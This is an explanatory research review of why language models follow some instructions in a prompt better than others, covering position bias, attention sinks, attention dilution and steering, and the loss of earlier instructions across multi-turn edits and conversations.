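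*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this result. Residual connections delay the first token's dominance, but in an infinitely deep model they prevent it only if attention's share of each update shrinks quickly enough from layer to layer. If the share is fixed, as with the half used in the table, the first token eventually dominates.

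The researchers then compared the theory with ten pretrained models of 28 to 80 layers. They measured how sensitive each model's next-token prediction was to each token in a 256-token input, and calculated how far the predicted influence would have to move to match the measurements. The average distance was 62% of the input's length for a theory without residual connections and 60% for one that fixed attention's share at half. It fell to 9% when they measured the share separately in each layer. Most of the measured influence profiles were broad, and many were U-shaped. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the attention part of the layers in six models, the ends of the profile shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

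*Lost in the Middle at Birth* found a U-shaped pattern of influence even before training, in a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights and an input of 2,048 tokens. The most influential position had about 100 times as much influence as the least influential before training, and about 1,000 times as much after. Training also added sharp peaks of influence at the boundaries between documents. List numbers and line breaks might create similar peaks at the start of each instruction in a prompt, but the experiment used 300-token documents rather than instructions.

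These studies measure influence, and greater influence may not mean better compliance. If a model needs only a little information from "no digits" to avoid digits, a tenfold difference in influence may not affect compliance. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) measured compliance directly at five positions in the file of standing rules that a coding agent reads. It found no detectable U-shape or trend, although the averages showed a possible weak primacy effect and the test could have missed a small effect.

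### Attention sinks

Many models put a large share of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured the attention from the last token of 4,096-token inputs. In all but the two lowest layers, the first token often received more than half of that attention.

A sink is not necessarily evidence of primacy, because the model may take very little information from it. Attention multiplies each token's weight by a "value" vector, which represents the token's content. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vectors are much smaller than those of other tokens, so even a large weight adds little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this small contribution is what makes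 sinks useful. Because the weights must add up to 1, a layer has to put its attention somewhere even when no other token has useful information. Putting it on a token with small value vectors keeps the layer from blending the tokens together too much.

In a chat, the first token is usually a formatting marker or the start of the system message, so it is rarely part of the user's first instruction. If the sink receives 60% of the attention, only 40% is left for the five tidal-power instructions and the rest of the text. This reduces the attention on each instruction without favouring the first over the fifth.

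Sinks could still support primacy indirectly. The 2025 paper *Lost in the Middle* disrupted whole attention layers that contained strong sinks in models trained to recall lists of words. Recall fell most for the first word, and the early words' advantage disappeared. Disrupting attention at other positions had only local effects. In a task that required only the last few words, disrupting the sink layers had no significant effect. The results connect sinks to primacy in recall, but the disrupted layers may also have had other functions.

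### Position encodings

A position encoding gives the model information about where tokens are. One type, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty from the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. If the penalty is *m* per token, the weight of a token *d* places back, relative to that of the current token, falls to e^(−*md*) of what it would otherwise be. With *m* = 0.1, that is 37% at a distance of 10 tokens and less than 0.01% at 100.

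This seems to guarantee strong recency, but information from distant tokens can still reach the end of the text in short forward hops, one per layer. Wu and colleagues calculated that, in a model with only attention layers, the distance with the most cumulative influence is roughly:

distance = number of layers / (e^*m* − 1)

With 32 layers and *m* = 0.1, the peak is about 300 tokens back, even though a single layer would give a token that far away almost no weight. Raising *m* to 0.5 moves the peak to about 50 tokens back. Stronger penalties therefore shift the peak towards recent text, while more layers shift it towards older text.

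Many current models instead use rotary position encoding (RoPE). The attention score measures how closely two vectors, the query and the key, point in the same direction. RoPE rotates each vector by an angle proportional to its token's position in the text, so the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. Different parts of the vectors rotate at different speeds. Wu and colleagues focused on the slowest parts, citing evidence that models rely on these most, and showed that they also give more weight to nearby tokens, though much less than ALiBi does.

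Over a short list, this preference is negligible. The slowest parts typically rotate by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token. Across the 60 tokens of the tidal-power prompt, that adds up to a third of a degree, which would lower the score of two perfectly aligned vectors by about 0.002%. Across 10,000 tokens, it adds up to 57 degrees, which would lower the score by almost half. The built-in decay could therefore matter in a long conversation, but it can hardly explain why some models in MOSAIC more reliably followed the later items in a list of 20.

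The faster-rotating parts of RoPE distinguish neighbouring tokens, and a model can learn to use them in either direction. RoPE by itself may create no preference. When *Lost in the Middle at Birth* removed RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 model, the profile of influence stayed almost identical. A position encoding may therefore affect a trained model less through its built-in decay than by letting the model learn during training which positions are important.

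### What training rewards

Wu and colleagues tested this by retraining their small networks on data in which the right answer was always first or last. Networks with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. Networks with causal masking but no encoding learned to favour only the start. The U-shape did not appear with evenly distributed training data or with the other uneven distributions they tried.

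The 2025 *Lost in the Middle* paper attributes the U-shape to two demands on memory. The researchers trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a version of Llama 3.2 from scratch on two tasks, using lists of 64 words. In free recall, the models had to reproduce the whole list in any order. In running span, they had to reproduce only the last one to seven words, so they had to recall words near the end more often during training.

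Running span produced recency, as expected. Free recall produced a kind of primacy even though it required every word equally. The models recalled nearly all the words but usually started at the beginning of the list and worked forward. When the researchers trained the models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the start and end of the list better than the middle. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything but began its answers from either end of the list. A task in which the models filled gaps in a sequence of symbols gave similar results.

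These results show that a mixture of demands is enough to create a U-shape, but they don't show that ordinary training text contains this mixture. In free recall, the models missed so few words that primacy was mainly about which words they produced first. This order could matter for required words if a report ends early, but its effect on a rule that applies to every sentence is less clear.

The training account and the finding that untrained models already have a U-shape can both be true. That U-shape is in how sensitive the model's output is to each token, while the training experiments measured correct answers. A model with random weights answers nothing correctly, so its architecture can only make some positions easier to learn from. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* suggests that this happens because the signals that adjust the model during training are also weakest for the middle of the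 input. Training on suitable data can partly overcome this disadvantage, as Hunyuan-A13B's improvement in the middle of long texts showed.

None of these training experiments used instructions, so they don't show whether the examples used to train a chat model to follow requests also train it to prioritize the first or last request in a list.

### Attention dilution

Because attention weights add up to 1, each new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one instruction token has a score 5 points higher than each of *n* other tokens, which all have equal scores. Its weight is:

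weight = e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*)

| Competing tokens | Weight of the instruction token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 1.5% |

The formula contains no term for position. When the model computes the next token of the answer, an instruction token at the start of the prompt and one at the end are weighted against the same set of tokens, so they get the same weight if they have the same score. Dilution can therefore explain why models follow instructions less reliably when the prompt contains more text, but not why they would follow the last instruction less reliably than the first.

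A position effect requires a second cause that makes the scores unequal. Suppose that position encoding gives one instruction token a score advantage of 5 and another an advantage of 4.5. With 100 other tokens, their attention weights are 44% and 27%. With 10,000, they are 1.5% and 0.9%. Dilution lowers both weights, but the first stays 1.65 times the second. A position effect might still appear only in longer prompts, because both instructions may get enough attention in a short prompt while the weaker one gets too little in a long prompt.

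The model's own answer also causes dilution. At the start of the tidal-power article, an instruction token with an advantage of 5 over about 60 others has a weight of 71%. After 250 tokens of the article, its weight falls to 32%. The model therefore has to follow "End with a question" when the instruction's weight is lowest. In a test that always put this instruction last in the prompt, the dilution would look like a position effect.

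Dilution is also easy to overstate. An advantage of about 9.6 instead of 5 would keep the weight at 60% among 10,000 competitors. Each tenfold increase in text requires only 2.3 more points of advantage to keep the weight the same, and training can teach a model to produce larger differences in scores. Failures in Vasileva's test were also close to independent, which suggests that following one instruction in a longer list doesn't require failing another. If it did, failures would be negatively correlated.

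### Attention to the system prompt over a conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study of dilution in conversations, found a pattern that the simple formula does not predict. Two copies of a chatbot talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a program to check whether the reply still followed the system prompt.

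In 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its system prompt less and less as each conversation went on. It also gradually began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen and could only have inferred from the partner's messages. Some of the decline may therefore come from the model imitating the conversation rather than losing track of its instruction.

The researchers then measured attention to the system prompt in a smaller model, Llama 2 7B. The system prompt's share of attention stayed almost constant while the model wrote each reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly, the share would also have fallen during replies. For example, a 50-token system prompt would receive 10% of the attention when the conversation reached 500 tokens and 6.7% after a 250-token reply. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's own text resembles what came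 before it, while new messages differ from it and compete with the system prompt for attention. They supported this with a proof for a simplified model. The published plot shows a single attention head (one of many attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer) over 12 conversations, so other heads may behave differently.

To test whether more attention to the system prompt would help, Li and colleagues changed the attention weights while the model was running. Their method raised the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, with *k* between 0 and 1, so *k* = 0.5 turns a share of 4% into 20%. This made Llama 2 70B follow its system prompt more consistently, but stronger settings lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. Both models date from 2023, and the smaller one could handle only 4,096 tokens, so the size of the decline is weak evidence about current models.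 The experiment is still important because it changed attention directly instead of only observing it.

### Experiments that increase attention to instructions

Later studies have tested the same idea on newer models and on instructions that a program can check. These experiments keep the prompt fixed and change only the attention, so they can show that attention affects compliance, whereas Zeng and colleagues' importance scores could show only that influence and compliance rise together.

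*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, a method that sets a minimum share of attention for the instructions. It raises their scores only when they receive less than 10% of the total. For example, if the instructions have 2% of the attention, SpotLight multiplies their weights by five and rescales all the weights to add up to 1, which gives the instructions 9.3%.

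SpotLight raised the average per-instruction rate of seven models on IFEval from 55% to 62%, and the all-instructions rate from 43% to 51%. An older method that applies a fixed change to selected attention heads raised the per-instruction rate by only about 1 point. SpotLight also improved the all-instructions rate on ManyIFEval prompts with ten instructions by more than 30% in relative terms.

Venkateswaran and Contractor also built 300 conversations of five turns each. Average accuracy fell by 18.2% over the five turns without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it. For Granite 3.1 8B, SpotLight reduced the decline from 22.1% to 6.3%. Too little attention to instructions therefore appears to cause about half of the average decline in these conversations. The rest could have other causes, or a 10% share of attention may still be too low in some layers.

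Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, tried a simpler change, which multiplies the weight of every instruction token by a constant *M* before softmax rescales the weights. In the dilution formula, this has the same effect as dividing the number of competing tokens by *M*:

weight = *M*e⁵ / (*M*e⁵ + *n*) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + *n*/*M*)

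With *M* = 10, an instruction token among 1,000 competitors gets 60% of the attention weight instead of 13%, the same share it would get among 100 competitors without the method. The method therefore reverses dilution, at least within a single layer.

The effect depended on the task. Llama 3 8B's success rate rose from 69% to 88% on instructions to express an emotion and from 86% to 93% on instructions to adopt a persona, but stayed at 62.5% on question-answering tasks. More attention to an instruction seems to help when the instruction has to overcome the model's usual way of answering, but it cannot supply knowledge or skill that the model lacks. Similarly, it might make a model less likely to overlook a word limit without making it better at counting words.

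Too much attention to an instruction can make a model neglect the rest of the prompt. In one of Guardieiro and colleagues' examples, the model was instructed to express sadness and the user asked for a definition of art. With SpotLight's minimum share of attention raised to 40%, the model described its sadness without answering the question. Venkateswaran and Contractor also reported incoherent text at extreme settings.

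These experiments show that attention to instructions as a group can affect compliance, but not that attention causes position effects, because both methods strengthen all the instructions together. Within a layer, SpotLight multiplies the weights of the first and last instructions by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. A direct test would be to use a model that follows the last instruction in a list less reliably than earlier ones, increase attention to that instruction alone, and check whether the gap closes.

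### Changes inside the model after training

Training can also improve instruction following permanently. *MulDimIF* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on 7,906 prompts, most of them with several constraints. It used reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to answers that met more constraints. All the training prompts were single-turn, but the models also improved on a separate multi-turn test.

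Ye and colleagues then compared the models' parameters before and after training. The largest relative changes were in the attention modules, spread fairly evenly across the layers. In a few sample prompts, words that stated a constraint, such as a required word count, became more important for the answer, while irrelevant words became less so. The researchers concluded that most of the improvement came from the changes to attention.

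This fits the results of the steering experiments, but it is weaker evidence because the size of a parameter change may not reflect its effect on the output. A more direct test would be to restore the original attention parameters in a trained model and measure how much of the improvement disappears. Ye and colleagues did not compare constraints by position, so their results do not show whether the training helped late instructions more than early ones.

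## One prompt versus a series of edits

A large comparison on programming tasks found that models followed the first of five instructions most reliably when all five came in one prompt, and the last one most reliably when they came one per turn. In a series of edits, each edit may undo the work of an earlier one, and no edit follows the last instruction, so the last instruction could have an advantage even if the model doesn't pay more attention to recent text.

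### The SWE-IF experiment

*SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in October 2025 as *Vibe Checker*, compared the two methods on 31 models. The researchers wrote 30 instructions about the style and construction of Python code, such as keeping every line to 79 characters, using at most two branches per function, or documenting the code in a particular format. A program checks whether each instruction was followed, and 27 of the 30 checks use Ruff, a tool that enforces style rules. The researchers left out instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time without writing worse code.

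The researchers added five instructions to each of 2,195 existing problems, of which 1,140 are practical programming tasks (Big-SWE-IF) and 1,055 are contest problems (Live-SWE-IF). For each problem, they shuffled the 30 candidate instructions, and Claude 4 Opus went down the list once, keeping those that were relevant and did not conflict with any it had already kept. The instructions stayed in this shuffled order for the test, so almost any kind could come first or last, but each problem had only one order.

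In single-turn generation, the five instructions follow the problem as a numbered list. In multi-turn editing, the model first solves the problem without the instructions, then rewrites the code to follow one new instruction per turn. The whole conversation stays in its context, and only the last version of the code counts. The Live-SWE-IF results cover 24 models, because the other seven too often failed to return a complete answer.

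### Opposite ends of the list

The published tables give a success rate for every model and position. Averaged over the models, the rates are:

| Benchmark and method | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-SWE-IF, one prompt | 76.0% | 72.6% | 72.3% | 72.7% | 73.8% |
| Big-SWE-IF, editing | 74.7% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Live-SWE-IF, one prompt | 68.2% | 66.4% | 67.9% | 66.0% | 67.1% |
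| Live-SWE-IF, editing | 69.7% | 69.5% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 73.9% |

On both benchmarks, models on average follow the first instruction best when given a single prompt and the last instruction best when given a series of edits. Zhong and colleagues also describe a U-shape on Big-SWE-IF, even though the prompts were a few hundred tokens long, far shorter than those in which Liu and colleagues found the pattern in 2023. Live-SWE-IF showed no clear U-shape.

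The recency effect in editing is more consistent than the primacy effect in single prompts. In editing, 29 of the 31 models on Big-SWE-IF and 20 of the 24 on Live-SWE-IF followed the last instruction most often. In single prompts, 27 models followed the first instruction most often on Big-SWE-IF, but only 9 did on Live-SWE-IF, where the average rate for the first instruction was 0.3 percentage points higher than for the third.

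Chance may explain some of the smaller differences. All the models received the same instructions in the same positions, so if some positions happened to get easier instructions, averaging over models does not remove the effect. On Live-SWE-IF, models followed the third instruction more reliably than the second and fourth with both methods, which suggests that the third position happened to get slightly easier instructions. The dip in the second position on Big-SWE-IF, which produces most of the U-shape in editing, also appears with both methods.

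Comparing the two methods at the same position removes most of this luck. On Big-SWE-IF, editing did 1.3 points worse than a single prompt on the first instruction and 5.1 points better on the last. On Live-SWE-IF, it did 1.5 points better on the first and 6.8 points better on the last. The wording differed between the methods (for example, "Write code ensuring..." became "Review the code and..."), but it differed at every position, so it is unlikely to explain why editing's advantage grew. Editing therefore favours later instructions more than a single prompt does, even if the exact shape of each curve is uncertain.

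The size of the effect varies widely between models. When editing on Big-SWE-IF, DeepSeek V3 followed the first instruction 62% of the time and the last 76% of the time. GPT-5's rate stayed between 86% and 87% at every position.

### Uptake and survival

The fifth instruction in a single prompt is only the last item in a list, but in a series of edits it is the one the model has just applied. The changes the model made for the first instruction have to remain intact through four more rewrites.

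A simple model separates two chances. Uptake (*u*) is the chance that the language model follows an instruction in the version it writes immediately after receiving it. Survival (*s*) is the chance that a later edit leaves that instruction intact. If both stay constant and the language model never repairs a broken instruction, the final success rate for instruction *j* of *k* is:

final rate = *u* × *s*^(*k* − *j*)

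Suppose that uptake is 88% and survival is 97% per edit. These are invented figures, not measurements:

| Instruction | Later edits | Final rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 78% |
| 2nd | 3 | 80% |
| 3rd | 2 | 83% |
| 4th | 1 | 85% |
| 5th | 0 | 88% |

The result is a 10-point recency effect, even though the language model follows each new instruction equally well and its attention to an instruction does not depend on position.

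On Big-SWE-IF, models followed the first instruction 80.5% of the time when it was the only edit, and 74.7% of the time after four more edits. On Live-SWE-IF, the rate fell from 75.6% to 69.7%. If the one-edit and five-edit tests used the same first instructions, a rough estimate for both benchmarks is that 98% of the first instructions being followed before each later edit were still followed after it.

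Models followed the last of five instructions 78.9% of the time on Big-SWE-IF and 73.9% on Live-SWE-IF, slightly below the rate for a single edit. They were therefore no better at following a new instruction in the fifth turn than in the first. The recency effect seems to arise because models stop following earlier instructions.

A constant survival rate would produce a steady rise from the first instruction to the last, however, and most of the measured rise comes between the fourth and fifth. This could happen if some instructions break much more easily than others. For example, a later edit is more likely to push a line over 79 characters than to bring back an outdated name for an error. The fragile instructions would mostly break at the next edit, and those that survived it would rarely break afterwards. Later rewrites may also have flattened the curve by fixing what earlier versions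 broke, since the system message told models to satisfy every instruction in the conversation.

### Neglect or overwriting

Scoring every version of the answer separates instructions that the model never applied (neglect) from those that it applied and later undid (overwriting). Suppose that the user of the tidal-power prompt asks for exactly three paragraphs in the first turn, and a program checks the paragraph count after each of the five turns:

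| After turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Overwriting | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |

In the second row, the model broke the paragraph rule when it made the third-turn edit, which banned digits. From many such records, a tester can calculate uptake at each turn and survival for each later edit. Falling uptake would mean models have more trouble with new instructions as the conversation grows. Steady uptake with low survival would mean the main problem is keeping earlier work intact.

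Attention can still play a part in overwriting. The model might add a fourth paragraph because it attends too little to the original request, or because it made a poor edit to the ending. To test this, someone could take the three-paragraph draft and ask for the next edit in two new conversations, only one of which includes the original instruction. If the draft kept its three paragraphs more often in that conversation, the model would still be using the instruction. Equal rates would mean that including the instruction did not help.

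The SWE-IF results, like the multi-turn results in *Order Matters*, cannot make these distinctions because they cover only the final version.

### Reports that lose earlier corrections

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured uptake and survival separately in five deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Each of 266 research questions came with a checklist of points that a good report should cover. A language model judged whether the agent's report covered each point fully, partly or not at all. A simulated user then asked the agent to add one of the missing points, and the judge scored the revised report against the whole checklist.

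The researchers calculated the damage as:

break rate = points that lost coverage / points at least partly covered before

The agents added the requested point 90% to 94% of the time, but 24% to 39% of the points they had already covered got worse. Even when the request was only to change the format, 14% to 28% of previously covered points got worse. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in an article about the software company Palantir, and the agent dropped a paragraph about the company's stock market listing.

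An inconsistent judge could make it look as if a revision had removed a point that was still there. To check for this, two of the researchers reviewed 30 apparent breaks. They agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on the original reports and 97% of those on the revisions, so most of the measured damage seems to be real.

In a longer test on 75 questions, the user made one new request in each of three revisions. Agents continued to meet about 90% of the new requests but stopped meeting some of the earlier ones, even though these were still in the input. After the first revision, the report from Perplexity's agent, Sonar, met 90% of all requests made so far, but after the third it met only 66%.

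The uptake-and-survival model gives an estimate of how quickly Sonar lost earlier corrections. After three revisions, the latest request has survived no later edits, the one before it has survived one, and the first has survived two. With a constant uptake of 90%:

0.90 × (1 + *s* + *s*²) / 3 = 0.66

This gives an earlier request about a 70% chance of surviving each revision. The report would still meet the first request about 45% of the time, compared with 90% for the latest. The 30% loss per revision is close to the 34% break rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Sonar's reports in the main test. Sonar lost earlier requests about as often as it lost other content, so there is little sign that explicitly asking for a point protected it.

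These losses are much larger than those in SWE-IF, but the tasks differ greatly. A research agent may search the web again and rewrite thousands of words, while a SWE-IF model edits a short program.

### Damage without any earlier instructions

Models can also damage a document when they have no earlier instructions to remember. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) asked 19 models to make a series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each edit began a new session in which the model saw only the current files and one instruction. Any damage that built up over the series therefore came from the edits themselves, not from losing track of older messages.

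The researchers paired each edit with its reverse. For example, the model split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so a program could measure the damage by comparing the final file with the original.

After ten such pairs, or 20 edits, the documents edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9% for similarity to the originals. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.5%, while the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Scores have risen quickly from GPT-4o's 14.7%, so models released since spring 2026 may do less damage.

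Most of the loss came from a few bad edits. Laban and colleagues found that pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss. About 45% of GPT-5.4's series had no such drop. A survival rate of 97% can therefore mean that most edits do almost no harm and an occasional one does a lot.

In the invented example with 88% uptake and 97% survival, the final answer would follow all five instructions 39% of the time if failures were independent. That rate would be higher if one bad rewrite tended to break several instructions at once.

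Shorter documents degraded less. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of 10,000. A 250-token article on tidal power should be at even less risk. Letting models edit files with tools did not help. GPT-5.4's score fell slightly, to 68.3%, and models often still wrote out the files themselves instead of changing them with code.

Python was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98% after 20 edits. The SWE-IF tasks also used Python, so careless copying is probably not the main reason that models stopped following earlier instructions there. It is more likely that a new change interfered with an old rule, as when added documentation makes a line too long. However, the two tests measure different things, since a program can keep all its content and still break a style rule.

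An earlier test of repeated edits is harder to interpret. In *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, FineEdit, to make precise changes to articles, code, database commands and LaTeX documents. They scored how closely its output matched a reference text on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.92 for single edits and 0.83 for a series of edits, each applied to the result of the previous one. The score fell from 0.85 to 0.70 for encyclopedia text but barely changed for code.

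The researchers attribute the decline to errors that build up from turn to turn, but they scored only the final text and used different test items for the single and repeated edits. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.83 on single edits to database commands and 0.96 on repeated ones, which suggests that the repeated edits in that category were easier. Differences between the test items may also explain part of the overall decline.

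### More instructions followed, more code broken

Despite the losses from overwriting, editing usually improved compliance in SWE-IF. It raised the all-instructions rate by 3 to 4.5 percentage points on Big-SWE-IF and by about 8 on Live-SWE-IF. With five instructions on Big-SWE-IF, GPT-5 gained the most, rising from 34% to 49%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that editing lets a model make a targeted change for each new instruction instead of fitting them all into one attempt. Editing also gives the model six attempts at writing the code instead of one, which takes more computation.

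The cost is that more of the code stops working. The researchers ran each program's original tests and measured the relative fall in the share of problems solved:

regression = (share solved without instructions − share solved with them) / share solved without instructions

With five instructions on Big-SWE-IF, the share of problems solved fell by an average of 5.76% when one prompt gave all the instructions and 9.31% when they were given as a series of edits. A model that originally solved half of the problems would then solve about 47% with one prompt and 45% with a series of edits. On Live-SWE-IF, the average drops were 6.6% and 9.9%.

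Overwriting may explain this loss too. Working code is in effect an extra requirement that comes before the others, and each of the five rewrites could break it. With a single prompt, the model can plan the solution and the style together.

Some models do not fit this trade-off. On Big-SWE-IF, Claude 4 Opus followed all five instructions in 46.75% of single-prompt answers and 42.11% of edited ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 mini also did better with a single prompt. On Live-SWE-IF, editing broke less code than a single prompt did for 9 of the 24 models. One was Claude 4 Opus, whose regression was 2.34% with editing and 8.96% with a single prompt. It also followed all five instructions more often when editing.

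When revising a draft, combining several changes in one message may be safer than asking for them one by one. When Chen and colleagues put more missing points in a single request, the agents still added most of them, and the break rate for that revision fell. Combining requests also reduces the number of revisions, each of which could lose earlier work.

The choice of system for the revision also matters. When Chen and colleagues gave some reports to a separate model that followed instructions well and could search the web, the break rate on content requests fell from 30% to 11% for OpenAI's agent and from 26% to 10% for DR Tulu, an open agent. Much of the damage was therefore avoidable, although the citations in the revised reports still got worse.

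## Instructions given early in a long conversation

Some instructions apply to every later reply. For example, a teacher might begin a conversation with "Never use digits in anything you write for me" and then ask for articles on ten subjects. If digits appear in the tenth article, the instruction seems to have lost its effect. In other conversations, the user describes a single task over several messages, and the final answer has to reflect all of them.

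At least four things could explain the digits in the tenth article. The distance between the instruction and the answer has grown to thousands of tokens. The conversation also has more turns, which might make the instruction harder to follow even if each turn is short. A digit may have slipped into the fourth article, and the model may be imitating its own earlier answers. Or the teacher may have asked for "more hard facts", which makes numbers more likely.

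In an ordinary conversation, all four grow together, so a falling success rate doesn't reveal which one is responsible. An experiment has to change one and hold the others as steady as possible:

| Possible cause | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | whether unrelated turns come before or after the instruction | the number of turns |
| Number of turns | whether the user's text arrives in one message or several | the user's text |
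| The model's own answers | the content of its earlier replies | the user's messages and the length of the replies |
| Later requests | whether the user asks for changes or just says "Continue" | the number of turns |

### Early tests over several turns

*MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gave 11 models a standing instruction in the first turn, such as a ban on commas, and checked whether they followed it over ten turns. Every model except GPT-4 had trouble following the instruction as the conversation grew. Scores also fell in a task where each turn added a requirement, but the growing number of requirements could explain that by itself.

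The same ambiguity affects any benchmark that adds instructions turn by turn and reports only the score at each turn. Multi-IF, another benchmark from 2024, added program-checkable instructions to conversations. According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), Multi-IF expands IFEval's prompts into 4,501 conversations in eight languages.

Kwan and colleagues went further and isolated distance. In one task, the user provides a document and then gives instructions about it. The researchers inserted unrelated turns from real conversations either before the document or between the document and the instructions. Both versions add the same number of turns, but only the second increases the distance to the document. GPT-4 graded the answers out of 10:

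| Model | No extra turns | Six before the document | Six after the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.79 | 7.65 | 7.97 |
| Vicuna 13B | 6.62 | 5.89 | 5.56 |
| Qwen 14B | 6.30 | 6.18 | 5.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.53 | 6.83 | 6.08 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 6.90 | 6.89 | 6.33 |

Distance mattered for the four open models, which scored 0.3 to 1.0 points lower when the extra turns came after the document, but it did not hurt GPT-4. All of these models date from 2023. The extra turns also separated them from a document they had to consult, so the task is closer to retrieval than to remembering an earlier instruction, such as a ban on commas.

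The models' own replies mattered more in another experiment. On tasks that depend on something the user said in the first turn, Kwan and colleagues replaced each model's earlier replies with human-checked GPT-4 replies. Mixtral's score rose from 3.21 to 7.11 and Vicuna's from 4.64 to 7.32, although the first turn was still the same number of turns back. GPT-4 had little room to improve and rose from 9.71 to 9.89. Part of the improvement may come from the good replies serving as examples rather than from the removal of bad ones.

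### Tasks that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2025) studied requests that start out incomplete. They took 90 to 120 prompts for each of six tasks from existing benchmarks. A language model split each prompt into pieces and reworded them as a user might say them, and the researchers checked and edited the results. The first piece states the goal, and each of the others adds one detail. For example, in one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and two melt every 15 minutes.

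Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could try to answer at any turn, and its best attempt counted. This gave it an advantage over the single-prompt setting, where it had only one attempt.

A lower score in conversation might simply mean that the rewording had lost information. As a control, the researchers therefore put all the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list. Models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100, are typical:

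| Task | Original prompt | All pieces in one prompt | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% in relative terms. The models released in 2025 (o3, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and Command A) declined about as much as the older and smaller ones. This was also true of the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1.

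### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and split the drop in performance into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a task, roughly how well it does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%.

Two models with the same average can differ on both measures. A model that always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four averages 60%, with an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. A model that solves nine of the problems in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 60%, but its aptitude and unreliability are both 90.

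The large rise in unreliability partly reflects how these measures work. Four of the six tasks have pass-or-fail scores. If a model's chance of success drops from 95% to 60% on every problem, most problems will have at least two successes and two failures in ten runs. Aptitude then stays near 100 and unreliability jumps to nearly 100, although the only change is that the model has become worse at every problem. The split between aptitude and unreliability shows that models can often still solve the task in conversation, but not that randomness is a separate cause of failure.

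### Why the pieces cause trouble

Distance is unlikely to explain the loss, since most of these conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens. The number of turns explains only part of it. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues divided 31 prompts into one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one piece to 49 with two and 71 with eight. They concluded that the number of pieces matters little once there are two, which fits GPT-4o mini's results better than GPT-4o's.

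In a translation task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did no worse when the user supplied two more sentences per turn than when they received the whole document at once. Each turn could be handled on its own because a new sentence does not affect the translation of earlier ones, unlike a new detail about melting snowballs, which changes the whole answer.

Answering too early appears to be a major cause. On the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. A model that answers early has to guess the missing details, and it may keep those guesses after the user supplies the real ones. Correct programs written over several turns were also 27% longer than those written from a single prompt, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

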